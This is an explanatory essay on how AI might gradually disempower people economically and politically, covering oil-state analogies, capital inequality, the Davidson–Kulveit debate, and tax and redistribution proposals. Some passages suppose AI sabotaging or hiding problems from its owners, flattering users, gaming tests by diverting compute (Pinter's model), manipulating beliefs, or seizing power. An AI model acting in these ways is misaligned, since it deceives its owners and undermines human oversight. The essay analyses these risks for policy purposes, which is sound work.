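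Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt, as in Oman. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring. A ruler who funds hospitals to keep the peace could later decide that repression is cheaper, and AI surveillance and armed drones would make revolt much less of a threat.

Norway, too, is a less reassuring example than it seems. About 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the state has always needed Norwegians to work, run public offices and serve in the army. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a great deal of money its people did not earn by working, but not what would happen if the state no longer needed them at all.

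### Did armies and taxes win people their rights?

Many historians argue that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings wanted more taxes. War may have had a similar effect. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it extended the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30. A property requirement that kept soldiers from voting would have been hard to justify.

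*The Intelligence Curse* draws on an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 work by MacInnes and colleagues, about the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have the best weapons, and these warriors dominated the battlefield from their chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so large infantry armies replaced the elite, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. States that kept the old system risked defeat by those that didn't. If the strongest army needed hardly any soldiers, the same pressure would concentrate power instead of spreading it.

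Industry, like war, gave governments a reason to value ordinary people. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026) describes the economist Daron Acemoglu's work on how democratic participation grew along with industry in Britain, the United States and other countries. Kulveit and colleagues add that South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers to develop, and became democracies about two generations later. The state's need for workers may have helped people in these countries win rights, but they also had to organise and demand them.

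Being needed is not enough to secure citizens' rights. The Soviet Union, for example, was a dictatorship even though it relied on its people for labour and an enormous army. The threat of invasion or unemployment can also make people accept a bad government that needs them.

Some people have won rights even though the state did not need them as soldiers or taxpayers. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them for an army. In 1975, the United States gave disabled children a right to free public education. The law included children who would never be able to work, so the financial argument for schools cannot explain it. But New Zealand's women did much of the country's work, paid and unpaid, and the American children had parents who worked, voted and took school authorities to court. These cases show that a society can extend rights to people it doesn't need, but it still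 needed the people who extended them.

### How closely does AI income resemble oil income?

An oil state can sell its oil through a company it owns, but profits from AI would usually go first to private firms, and a parliament would have to decide how much to tax them. Voters could influence that decision, as they influence taxes now. In Ross's data, taxes on company profits count towards the kind of revenue associated with more democracy. However, he combined them with taxes on people, so his result cannot show whether a government that taxes ten companies behaves like one that taxes ten million workers.

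The history of oil before the 1970s suggests that a government will still depend on its people as long as private companies keep most of the income from AI. Those companies might, however, become powerful enough to resist taxation. If governments owned the AI systems or took most of the profit, they would be more like governments funded by oil, and people would depend on the state for their income.

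AI could also make it easier for governments to afford generosity. If public services cost £50 billion and government revenue rose from £100 billion to £1,000 billion, the services would take 5 per cent of revenue instead of half. Even a selfish government might pay that to avoid trouble. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, so people without power could not rely on this support for long. Oil states give some support to both views, since Oman's rulers shared their wealth and Equatorial Guinea's kept it.

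The largest difference between oil and AI is that AI could replace soldiers and officials. Every oil-rich ruler has needed thousands of people to guard the palace, collect customs duties and arrest opponents, and they could all refuse. The same is true in a democracy. If a president loses an election and won't leave, the result depends on whether soldiers and officials keep obeying him. Taxes from AI companies would make it easier for him to ignore the voters, but he would still need people to help him. Automated police and armies could remove that need, which makes them a greater threat to democracy than AI income alone.

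## Would everyone lose power, or everyone except owners?

If AI did all the work, the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and for now only people can own things. So gradual disempowerment might leave a small group of owners more powerful than anyone has ever been, instead of disempowering everyone. Most people would lose influence either way, because they own very little capital. The difference still matters because a government that answered to voters could tax human owners, but if no person controlled the economy, there might be nobody able to change its course.

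### Where the income would go

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. A company pays no wages to an AI system it owns, so the system's earnings go to the company's shareholders. In the earlier example, households' share of spending fell from 70 to 7 per cent. Unless AI systems own property, people also receive the other 93 per cent, as owners.

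Even if AI systems did earn wages, Davidson thinks the wages might be very low. Anyone could create more AI workers by building more computers, and competition between these workers would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. He also sees no reason why competition would force people to give AI systems property. An owner can let AI run her company without supervision and still keep the profit.

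Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still choose what to pay for. When people become addicted to bad entertainment, others will see them do worse and learn to avoid it. Davidson does not consider this argument conclusive. Kulveit replied in the comments on his post that culture largely determines what people want. For example, a billionaire can pick up his opinions from anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money.

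### How much capital do most people own?

Even if Davidson is right, people who own nothing would receive none of this income. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 per cent owned no company shares.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini of 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

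Incomes would probably become even more unequal than that, because rich and poor people own different things. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. People could still live in these homes, but homes don't help anyone build robots or run data centres. Shares in companies that use AI would gain much more value, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is already well over 0.9.

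Small shareholders' income would depend on the rate of return. Someone with $50,000 in shares gets $2,500 a year at 5 per cent, but $25,000 at 50 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent, so modest savings might become enough to live on. But someone with no savings would get nothing at any rate of return, and would have no wage to save from.

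The gap could also keep growing. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth becomes increasingly concentrated unless something like a war or heavy taxation intervenes, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A workshop with more hammers than carpenters gains little from another hammer but a lot from another carpenter, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. If robots could use the hammers themselves, accumulating capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages in this way.

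An essay discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that inequality would freeze, because equally good AI investment advice would make everyone's capital grow at the same rate. But equal returns preserve people's shares of wealth only if they also save the same share of their income. Suppose two families start with the same capital and earn 10 per cent a year on it. If one reinvests nine-tenths of that income and the other half, the first will have about six and a half times as much after 50 years.

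Owners may not all earn equal returns either. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and only their founders, early staff and large investors can get shares. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

People in poor countries could be left furthest behind. Poor countries have been able to grow faster than rich ones because imported machines and know-how can make their many workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to depend roughly on how much capital each already has.

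People without capital might still have political power. *The Intelligence Curse* includes a modified version of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argues that AI would further entrench existing powers. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that people can have power because they can cause damage, even if nobody needs their work. Relying on this is dangerous, because if AI made it easier for anyone to cause a disaster, owners and governments would have a strong reason to watch everyone closely, and AI would help them do it.

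### Could the owners lose control too?

The first difficulty for owners is keeping their share of a quickly changing economy. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts that people could live off AI indefinitely in a competitive economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start. He compares these owners to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution.

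An owner could fall behind without losing any money. In an invented example, a woman owns 1 per cent of every company in an economy. The companies are worth £100 billion in total, so her stake is worth £1 billion. Over the next ten years those companies double in value, while new private companies in which she has no stake grow to be worth £1,800 billion. Her stake is now worth £2 billion, but her share of the total has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

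Davidson replies that people could have AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. Many people may be unable to buy into the best companies, but the same rules would probably exclude AI systems too. The new companies in the example would then belong to other people, so ownership would be more concentrated but humanity would not lose power.

Everyone, including owners, would lose power only if capital passed to something that no person controls. Kulveit describes how this could happen legally, without any AI disobeying. A philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees, and tells them to reinvest everything they earn. If he later changes his mind, neither he nor anyone else can redirect the money.

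Such a foundation could become very large. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent of all capital, people own the rest, and capital earns 20 per cent a year. If the foundation reinvests everything while people spend half their income, the foundation will own about 44 per cent of all capital after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and trusts that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income, and they note that AI could make it easier to bind heirs to a founder's wishes. They treat this as a cause of inequality between people, but if AI systems run the trusts, people as a whole could also lose control.

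Owners could also keep their property but stop making decisions. Kulveit points out that the British tax authority still collects money in the King's name. Centuries ago the king could spend much of it as he liked, but today he has very little say. An owner who approved whatever her AI adviser suggested might similarly have an enormous income but hardly any influence over how her companies earned it.

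A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and without noticing. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The history of the monarchy is therefore good evidence that formal and real power can separate, but not that powerful people would let this happen without noticing.

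Property also depends on the government. As Kulveit observes in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, owning something often means that a state or company keeps a row in a database, and that the state is willing and able to enforce the owner's claim. Davidson asks why this would matter more after AI than it does now, since owners already depend on the state. One answer is that a nurse who loses her savings today can live on her wages and start again, but someone with only dividends to live on could not recover from losing her property. Small owners would be especially vulnerable, because they would have less influence over the government than large ones.

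Kulveit compares many of the reassurances he hears to a shell game. When he says that people may lose economic power, he is told that governments will redistribute income. When he points out that governments may need their citizens less, he is told that democratic culture will restrain them. When he raises the problems with culture, people suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer may be reasonable, but it relies on an institution that AI may be weakening at the same time. Some institutions may still hold up, but someone who relies on governments to protect owners, for example, has to explain why governments would still do so.

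### Does everyone lose power only if AI is misaligned?

Davidson thinks it is hard to explain how everyone could lose power unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people in charge of it want. Misaligned AI might sabotage its owners' investments or hide a problem from them. If AI is aligned, he sees a much stronger case that a few people end up with most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

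Davidson's main reason is that the people at the top could protect themselves. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. Truthful AI advisers could warn these people that they were about to lose power through competition, and help them negotiate. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who broke an agreement. Even if competition became fierce, they might be able to retreat to safety and later take control of what their AI systems had gained.

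Kulveit disagrees that a few dozen people control large states and companies in this way. He thinks the people nominally in charge often serve the institution more than it serves them. For example, a chief executive who slowed her company down to protect humanity's influence might soon lose her job to someone who wouldn't. AI systems would then serve the company's interests, even though no individual had chosen that result.

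Leaders may also fail to make a deal that would benefit them all because they can't agree how to divide the gains. Or they may knowingly accept a bad bargain. A ruler might be happy to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. If such bargains gave him an advantage, his more patient rivals would be under pressure to make them too.

Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their systems for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies invest less and less in making it truthful. Countries can't agree to slow down because neither side can verify that the other's AI will keep its promises. To check, one country's AI would have to inspect the other's code and training data, which the other country won't allow until it trusts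 the AI doing the inspection.

Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks it unlikely on such a large scale. It also depends on AI that is misaligned enough to mislead people but not enough to seize power, and he doubts this state would last. If AI were mostly aligned, millions of copies could work on improving its alignment. If it were badly misaligned, it might sabotage that work, and the danger would be a sudden takeover. His argument assumes that people would want to fix the problem. A company whose customers liked flattery might be able to build more truthful AI but have no reason to sell it.

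Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. They will understand it better as it develops and will have more powerful AI to help them. A sudden takeover may leave no second chance, so he would rather work on preventing that first. But waiting helps only if people keep the means to act. In the earlier example of customer support agents, the union had less money each year to stop what was happening, even as everyone could see it more clearly. If power were concentrating among owners, the people with the most reason to object would also have the least influence.

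In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that people could lose power in the most radical ways only if AI systems became extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting such powerful systems is speculative.

### What economic models leave out

Most economic models of AI treat it as capital that people own and that does what they want. Kulveit cites Trammell and Patel's essay as one of two examples in a footnote to *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. He accepts that the mathematics in such work is usually right but objects to the assumptions, some of which are so familiar that economists don't state them.

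One assumption is that only people consume. If AI systems owned capital and had their own goals, they might spend money on them, and the economy could grow without producing anything for people. Another assumption is that people know what they want. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents, who can usually change her mind just by explaining things or showing her something new. An owner in that position might freely choose to give her wealth away.

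He also questions the distinction between capital and labour. A tractor is clearly capital, because it makes few decisions and can't learn another job. AI systems can learn and make decisions as workers do, but companies can own and copy them like machines. An economic model that treats them as better tractors rules out the possibility that they act for themselves.

Kulveit gives a calculation to show how quickly such assumptions add up. Suppose an analysis depends on ten assumptions, any of which could reverse its conclusion, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right:

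chance that all ten are right = 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

The figure is only an illustration. It treats the assumptions as independent, but, for instance, property rights are more likely to last if AI reliably serves its owners. The conclusion can also be right even if some of the assumptions are wrong.

Trammell and Patel state some of their assumptions. They say their essay explores what follows if AI brings about the world Piketty described, and they discuss how democracy might fail. But their prediction that the richest and most patient investors will eventually own almost everything depends on AI advisers that serve their clients and property rights that last for generations. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi likewise complains that people who argue about the economics of AI often rely on assumptions they have not stated or even noticed.

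An economist who commented on Kulveit's essay agreed with him and blamed academic publishing. The economist said reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so small changes to established ones are easier to publish.

A recent model drops the assumption that AI is obedient. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, people own every firm, but each firm's AI agent decides how to use its computing capacity. It can do useful work or divert some capacity to an unauthorised task, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. The agent tries to maximise:

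expected share of profit that survives × profit from useful work + score from the unauthorised task

Market prices discourage AI agents from diverting effort from useful work. When agents do less of this work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more.

But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of what all firms produce. Suppose another hour of useful work would add £10 to profit, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will wipe out that profit. The hour is then worth only £8 to the agent, while the test score is worth as much as before. More diversion makes useful work less attractive, which can lead to still more diversion. The same economy can settle into a state with little diversion, or into one with a lot of diversion, low profits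 and low consumption for people.

Owning AI therefore does not guarantee that people will receive what it could produce. In the basic model, the restraint on AI works only through wages, so it would disappear if firms no longer employed anyone. However, Pinter shows that the prices of goods can have a similar effect. He asked leading AI systems to suggest realistic parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence because the estimates are not measurements and came from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question.

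### Were institutions ever on most people's side?

Some evidence supports the critics described earlier, who doubt that institutions serve people well even now. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interest groups, the citizens generally lost.

Kulveit and his co-authors reply that they never claimed institutions were fair or gave people everything they wanted. Their argument requires only that institutions serve people to some extent, and that AI threatens this. Gilens and Page's finding may make the danger greater, because people with little say over policy depend more on being needed for their work. The finding also suggests that people who owned most of an automated economy would have a large say in how the government treated everyone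 else.

### Would handing over control be a mistake?

Davidson thinks that refusing to give AI more control could be a serious mistake, because people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might achieve their goals better than they would. He compares leaving important decisions to people when such an AI is available with leaving them to a ten-year-old. On this view, a minister who lets AI run the hospitals has not lost control if patients get the care she wanted for them.

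Kulveit replies that calling an AI "aligned" is incomplete without saying whom it is aligned with. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, he expects officials to end up approving its decisions without any real power over them. If it serves the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice that they were losing power and change the AI's goals. They could, but only if they kept the authority and knowledge to do so, and handing over decisions is much less risky when people can take them back.

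Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that people could lose most of their power peacefully without anything terrible happening. In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he draws the opposite lesson from Beren's example of the aristocracy. Aristocrats lost influence as industry grew, yet many became better off, and so did most other people. He thinks AI systems might also deserve moral consideration, in which case it would be wrong to judge the future only by how much of it people controlled.

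In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett distinguished between kinds of disempowerment. He wrote that people might receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income and still have a high standard of living, which would be relative but not absolute disempowerment in the terms used above. In the same discussion, he called this outcome "OK" and more or less what he expected by default, and he thought much worse outcomes were less likely.

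Whether they stayed well off would depend on laws they no longer controlled. AI systems might, for instance, legally buy up farmland for other uses until many people couldn't afford food. Barnett agrees that this would be terrible but expects so much abundance that providing for everyone would be easy. He compares people in that future to pensioners, who live comfortably on property and public support. He also points out that the law already protects each of us from a society that could easily overpower us.

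But the people who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, and those who enforce laws against theft and murder want those laws to protect them too. AI systems would not grow old and might not need the laws that protect people. Barnett's peaceful future would then last only as long as the systems running it were designed to care about people, or people could still stop them.

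## What could preserve people's income and influence?

People who lose their wages need another income and some influence over whoever provides it. Most proposals deal mainly with the income. A government payment can replace a wage, but people who live on it can't strike for more money as workers can, because they have no work to withhold. To protect their influence too, a proposal has to give them something that those in charge can't easily take back.

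### A basic income

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, trials have generally found that it does little to discourage work and improves people's well-being and financial security, but no country has made one permanent. Trials are weak evidence about a permanent payment, because people who know the money will stop have a reason to keep their jobs. People stopping work would matter less if machines could do their jobs, because the economy would lose little output.

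A universal payment has to grow with the economy. Suppose the average income is £60,000 and the government pays everyone £12,000. If the average rises tenfold and the payment stays the same, the income of people who live on it falls from a fifth of the average to a fiftieth. They might still afford the same groceries, but richer people would outbid them for homes. Linking the payment to total income from capital would prevent this, though owners of capital would then have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

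A basic income does little for people's influence, because the government that pays it can also cut it. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built up with oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Most Alaskans had other income to fall back on, which people in a fully automated economy might lack.

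### Public and individual ownership

A government could give people a share of the companies or machines that earn income, instead of paying them out of taxes. Under universal basic capital, everyone would own shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe this as a form of insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the dividends are small but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the dividends rise as wages fall.

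In one version, large firms would have to transfer part of their shares to a public fund, in which every citizen would hold an equal stake. A firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so that moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't reduce what it owed. Citizens would not be allowed to sell their stakes, because people who couldn't pay their rent might sell to richer people, and ownership could eventually become as unequal as before.

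A government could also buy shares for a public investment fund, or collect a tax in shares instead of cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to use such taxes to create public ownership in generative AI firms. A fund that buys shares at the market price needs money up front, and it may pay too much if investors already expect AI to be very profitable. Taking shares as tax avoids that cost, but existing shareholders would resist.

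Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns widely, but he doesn't say how. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a more detailed plan in which countries cap the production of robots and compute. Companies would have to bid for permits before they built either, which would make the permits harder to evade than a tax on profits. The state would pay the proceeds to its citizens, but a small group would still own the machines.

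Ownership can also give people influence over companies, but only if they control how their shares are voted. If a public fund owns 20 per cent of an AI company on citizens' behalf and a minister decides how the fund votes, citizens receive dividends but have no direct say in how the company is run. If each citizen instead held a right to some compute and leased it to companies, people could put pressure on those companies by refusing to renew their leases, much as workers can by striking. This would work only if the companies couldn't get enough compute elsewhere and the courts still enforced citizens' rights.

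### What should governments tax?

Taxes on wages could not pay for these schemes for long, because their revenue would shrink along with wages. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives a formula, which it takes from Korinek and Lockwood, for the most that such taxes can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)

Here e measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If e is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent of output when workers receive 60 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent of output when they receive 10 per cent of income.

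The main alternatives each have an obvious weakness:

| Tax on | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | It reaches money from any source once people spend it, and does little to discourage investment | It takes a larger share of poor people's income, unless the government returns the money to them |
| Use of AI | Governments could collect it through existing sales taxes | AI software may become so cheap that the tax raises little |
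| Compute and robots | They may eventually earn most of the economy's income | It discourages investment, and owners can move machines abroad |
| Land and energy | Land can't move abroad, and meters already record electricity use | Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today |

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, so a consumption tax can raise most of the revenue. In the second, AI systems own capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more data centres. A tax on people's consumption would miss that share, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital.

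They compare the second tax to a harvest, because whatever the government takes can no longer grow. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often assumed to be about 4 per cent. Suppose AI systems own £1,000 billion of capital, which grows to £1,200 billion in a year. A 4 per cent tax raises £48 billion and leaves £1,152 billion to grow. If this continued, annual revenue would roughly quadruple in ten years. With a different standard assumption about people's willingness to wait, the best rate is about 11 per cent. But a government can collect either tax only if it still has power over the AI systems that owe it.

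Economists disagree about token taxes, which charge for the small pieces of text or other output that AI produces. Korinek and Lockwood support them in the first stage if only final consumers pay. A person with a chatbot subscription would pay the tax, but an accountancy firm using the same chatbot for its work would not. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save taxes on compute and robots for the second stage, because taxing these earlier would discourage firms from investing in them.

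*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* instead ranks token taxes last. It predicts that software will become so plentiful that most income will go to the owners of the scarcer machines that run it, so revenue from a token tax would shrink just as people came to need it. Korinek and Lockwood look for the tax that least harms investment, while this survey looks for taxes that would still reduce inequality after full automation, and its simple framework omits most of the harm to investment. A government could therefore start with consumption and token taxes and tax compute later, provided its owners had not become powerful enough to stop it.

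Other researchers doubt that governments should single out AI for taxation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports that reviews by the IMF and the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, favoured broader taxes on capital or consumption. A robot tax is also hard to define, because a tax office would have to decide whether self-service tills and dishwashers count as robots. However, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, and suggests that this could happen soon.

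Workers may start losing income before AI companies earn enough to compensate them. In Jackson and Kanik's model of an AI monopoly, a tax on the monopoly's profits at first raises too little to compensate the workers whom AI replaces, so the government also has to tax the engineers and other workers who build AI, whose wages are rising. When AI production is competitive, keeping displaced workers as well off as before requires a tax rate that rises and then falls, because the cost becomes small compared with the engineers' growing pay. Giving displaced workers an equal share of the gains requires a rate that keeps rising.

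### What a tax on AI income could pay

This rough example uses round figures for a country about as rich as the United States. Output is $90,000 per person, and workers receive 60 per cent of it, or $54,000 per person. AI then halves total wages, and the $27,000 per person that workers lose goes to the owners of AI. The government taxes AI income at 40 per cent, but owners hide a fifth of that income. Before AI, the government collected a quarter of all wages in tax, so it must first replace $6,750 per person in lost revenue. It shares the rest equally among everyone, including children. The example assumes that prices, public services and other taxes stay the same, and that the AI tax costs nothing to collect and doesn't slow growth.

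The example assumes that if AI also doubles output, its owners receive the whole increase. In the last column, half of the AI income goes to foreign owners whom the tax can't reach.

| Per person per year | Output unchanged | Output doubles | Output doubles, half of AI income goes abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI income | $27,000 | $117,000 | $117,000 |
| AI income that the government can tax | $21,600 | $93,600 | $46,800 |
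| Revenue at 40 per cent | $8,640 | $37,440 | $18,720 |
| Lost tax on wages | $6,750 | $6,750 | $6,750 |
| **Payment to each person** | **$1,890** | **$30,690** | **$11,970** |

People lose an average of $20,250 in take-home pay. If output doesn't grow, the payment replaces only about 9 per cent of that, despite the high tax rate. If output doubles, the payment more than covers the average loss, unless much of the income goes abroad. A country that uses AI but owns little of it could therefore lose wages and gain little taxable income in return.

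Households would also differ widely from the average. A single man who lost a $60,000 salary, or $45,000 after tax, would be about a third worse off even with the $30,690 payment. A family of four that lost the same salary would receive $122,760.

### Slower adoption

Slowing the spread of AI would give people time to retire or find other work. Suppose a company employs 1,000 clerks, a tenth of whom leave at the end of each year. If AI takes over the work of 400 clerks at once, the company dismisses 400 people. If it waits and doesn't replace those who leave, it reaches the same size in five years without dismissing anyone.

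If AI saves £20,000 a year for each clerk it replaces, the delay costs the company about £22 million over the five years, or £55,000 for each dismissal avoided. It might be cheaper to let the company automate immediately and make it compensate the people it dismisses. Delay also doesn't help the young people who would have applied for the vacant jobs, and young people's employment seems to have suffered most so far.

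Restrepo thinks a central policy question is how to help workers share the risks of a sudden transition. In his model, wages change gradually when a shortage of compute holds automation back, so a cap on compute, like the one in the AI Futures Project's plan, could make the transition smoother. A cap would also slow growth, and companies could avoid it by building their data centres in countries without one.

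### Steering AI and reserving roles for people

Governments could also encourage companies to develop AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Stiglitz, cited by Korinek and Lockwood, argue that a tax on labour-replacing technology can do this by making technology that helps workers comparatively more profitable. Governments might begin by removing subsidies for automation. In the United States, a company that borrows to buy machines can sometimes deduct so much in interest and depreciation that its effective tax rate on the investment is negative, but it would owe payroll taxes on a worker who did the same job.

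Steering research towards AI that makes workers more productive stops working once human labour has lost most of its value, because little valuable labour is left for AI to improve. Governments could still steer research towards lowering the price of things people need, such as food and housing.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict how far AI can act on its own in some fields, and tax AI to subsidise human work in important sectors. They also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, which could rule out arrangements like the philanthropist's foundation described earlier.

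Reserving roles for people becomes more expensive as AI gets better. If an AI system could run a hospital's pharmacy for £1 million a year and people cost £3 million, a rule requiring people to run it would cost the hospital £2 million a year, and any extra mistakes they made could harm patients. The hospital would have a reason to keep the pharmacists in name only and let the AI do the work. Countries that gave up more of AI's benefits to protect their people might also fall behind those that gave up less. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

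### Does redistribution only move the problem?

The central objection to redistribution is that it makes people depend on the state for income just as the state stops needing them. A teacher who pays £8,000 a year in tax has a little power over the government, because she and millions of others could refuse to pay. If she loses her job and receives £20,000 a year from the government instead, she loses that power, and the government could stop her payments. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "shifting the burden" for relying on the state to solve an economic problem when AI may also be weakening people's influence over the state.

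One reply is to write each person's share into the constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not reduce it. Alaska's experience suggests that the wording would have to cover the payments as well as the fund. Dividing the assets among several independent funds would also help, because a government could seize one fund more easily than ten. But a constitutional right is useful only if officials obey the courts. A government with automated police could ignore a ruling that human police might have enforced against it.

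The case for reserving roles is therefore strongest in the courts, the police and the army. A country could let AI run its warehouses and still require people to judge cases, make arrests and command troops. This would cost far less than protecting every job, and people could still refuse an unlawful order. The greatest resistance would probably come from governments that fear losing a war to a country with a fully automated army.

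Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, which would represent individuals and keep up with AI-run institutions. For example, a delegate could read a 3,000-page bill overnight, tell a disabled man that the bill would cut his payments, and help him object with others in the same position. But he would need to know that the delegate served him and not the company that built it. He could also lose his influence to the delegate itself if he approved whatever it proposed.

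Giving people more direct votes might not be enough either. If AI could manipulate what people believe, a government that followed every change in public opinion would be more exposed to that manipulation.

There is still a case for redistribution despite these difficulties, because without it people who lost their wages and owned nothing would have no income and very little influence. But the difficulties give people a reason to secure their rights early, while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes. People will have much less to bargain with once they depend on a payment.

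### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

Existing laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's new rules on dismissals and layoff notices, mostly govern how organisations use AI, not who receives the income from it. They may help a worker challenge a decision, but they would not provide her with any income if AI could do her job.

AI companies have proposed ways to preserve people's income. Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI as saying in 2026 that governments could rely more on taxes on capital, such as higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven" returns. They also quote Dario Amodei as saying in 2025 that the answer would involve taxes on "people like me" and perhaps specifically on AI companies. A company that supports such taxes in general could still oppose a particular bill that would tax it.

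In 2026, proposals for new taxes centred on a levy on the use of AI. Compute permits, universal basic capital and public claims on compute were still only ideas, as were taxes on AI systems that own capital, since no such systems exist yet. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share exceptionally large profits. Companies make these promises voluntarily, so the clauses give people a secure income only if a court can enforce them after the company has become very powerful.

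### How to measure human influence

Income statistics would not reveal whether people were keeping their influence, since people could become richer while losing it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking other indicators as well:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
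| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; AI's ability to persuade people and invent ideologies |
| Politics | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces; how well elections and other democratic methods still change what governments do |

They also want to track AI's part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying.

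Some of these indicators would be hard to measure. A chief executive who approves an AI system's plan in five minutes might report that she made the decision herself. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. The last political indicator is the closest to what matters, because it concerns results. Researchers could record what voters asked for at each election and how much of it governments delivered. They would need to start while people still have influence, because otherwise they would have no baseline for measuring any loss.
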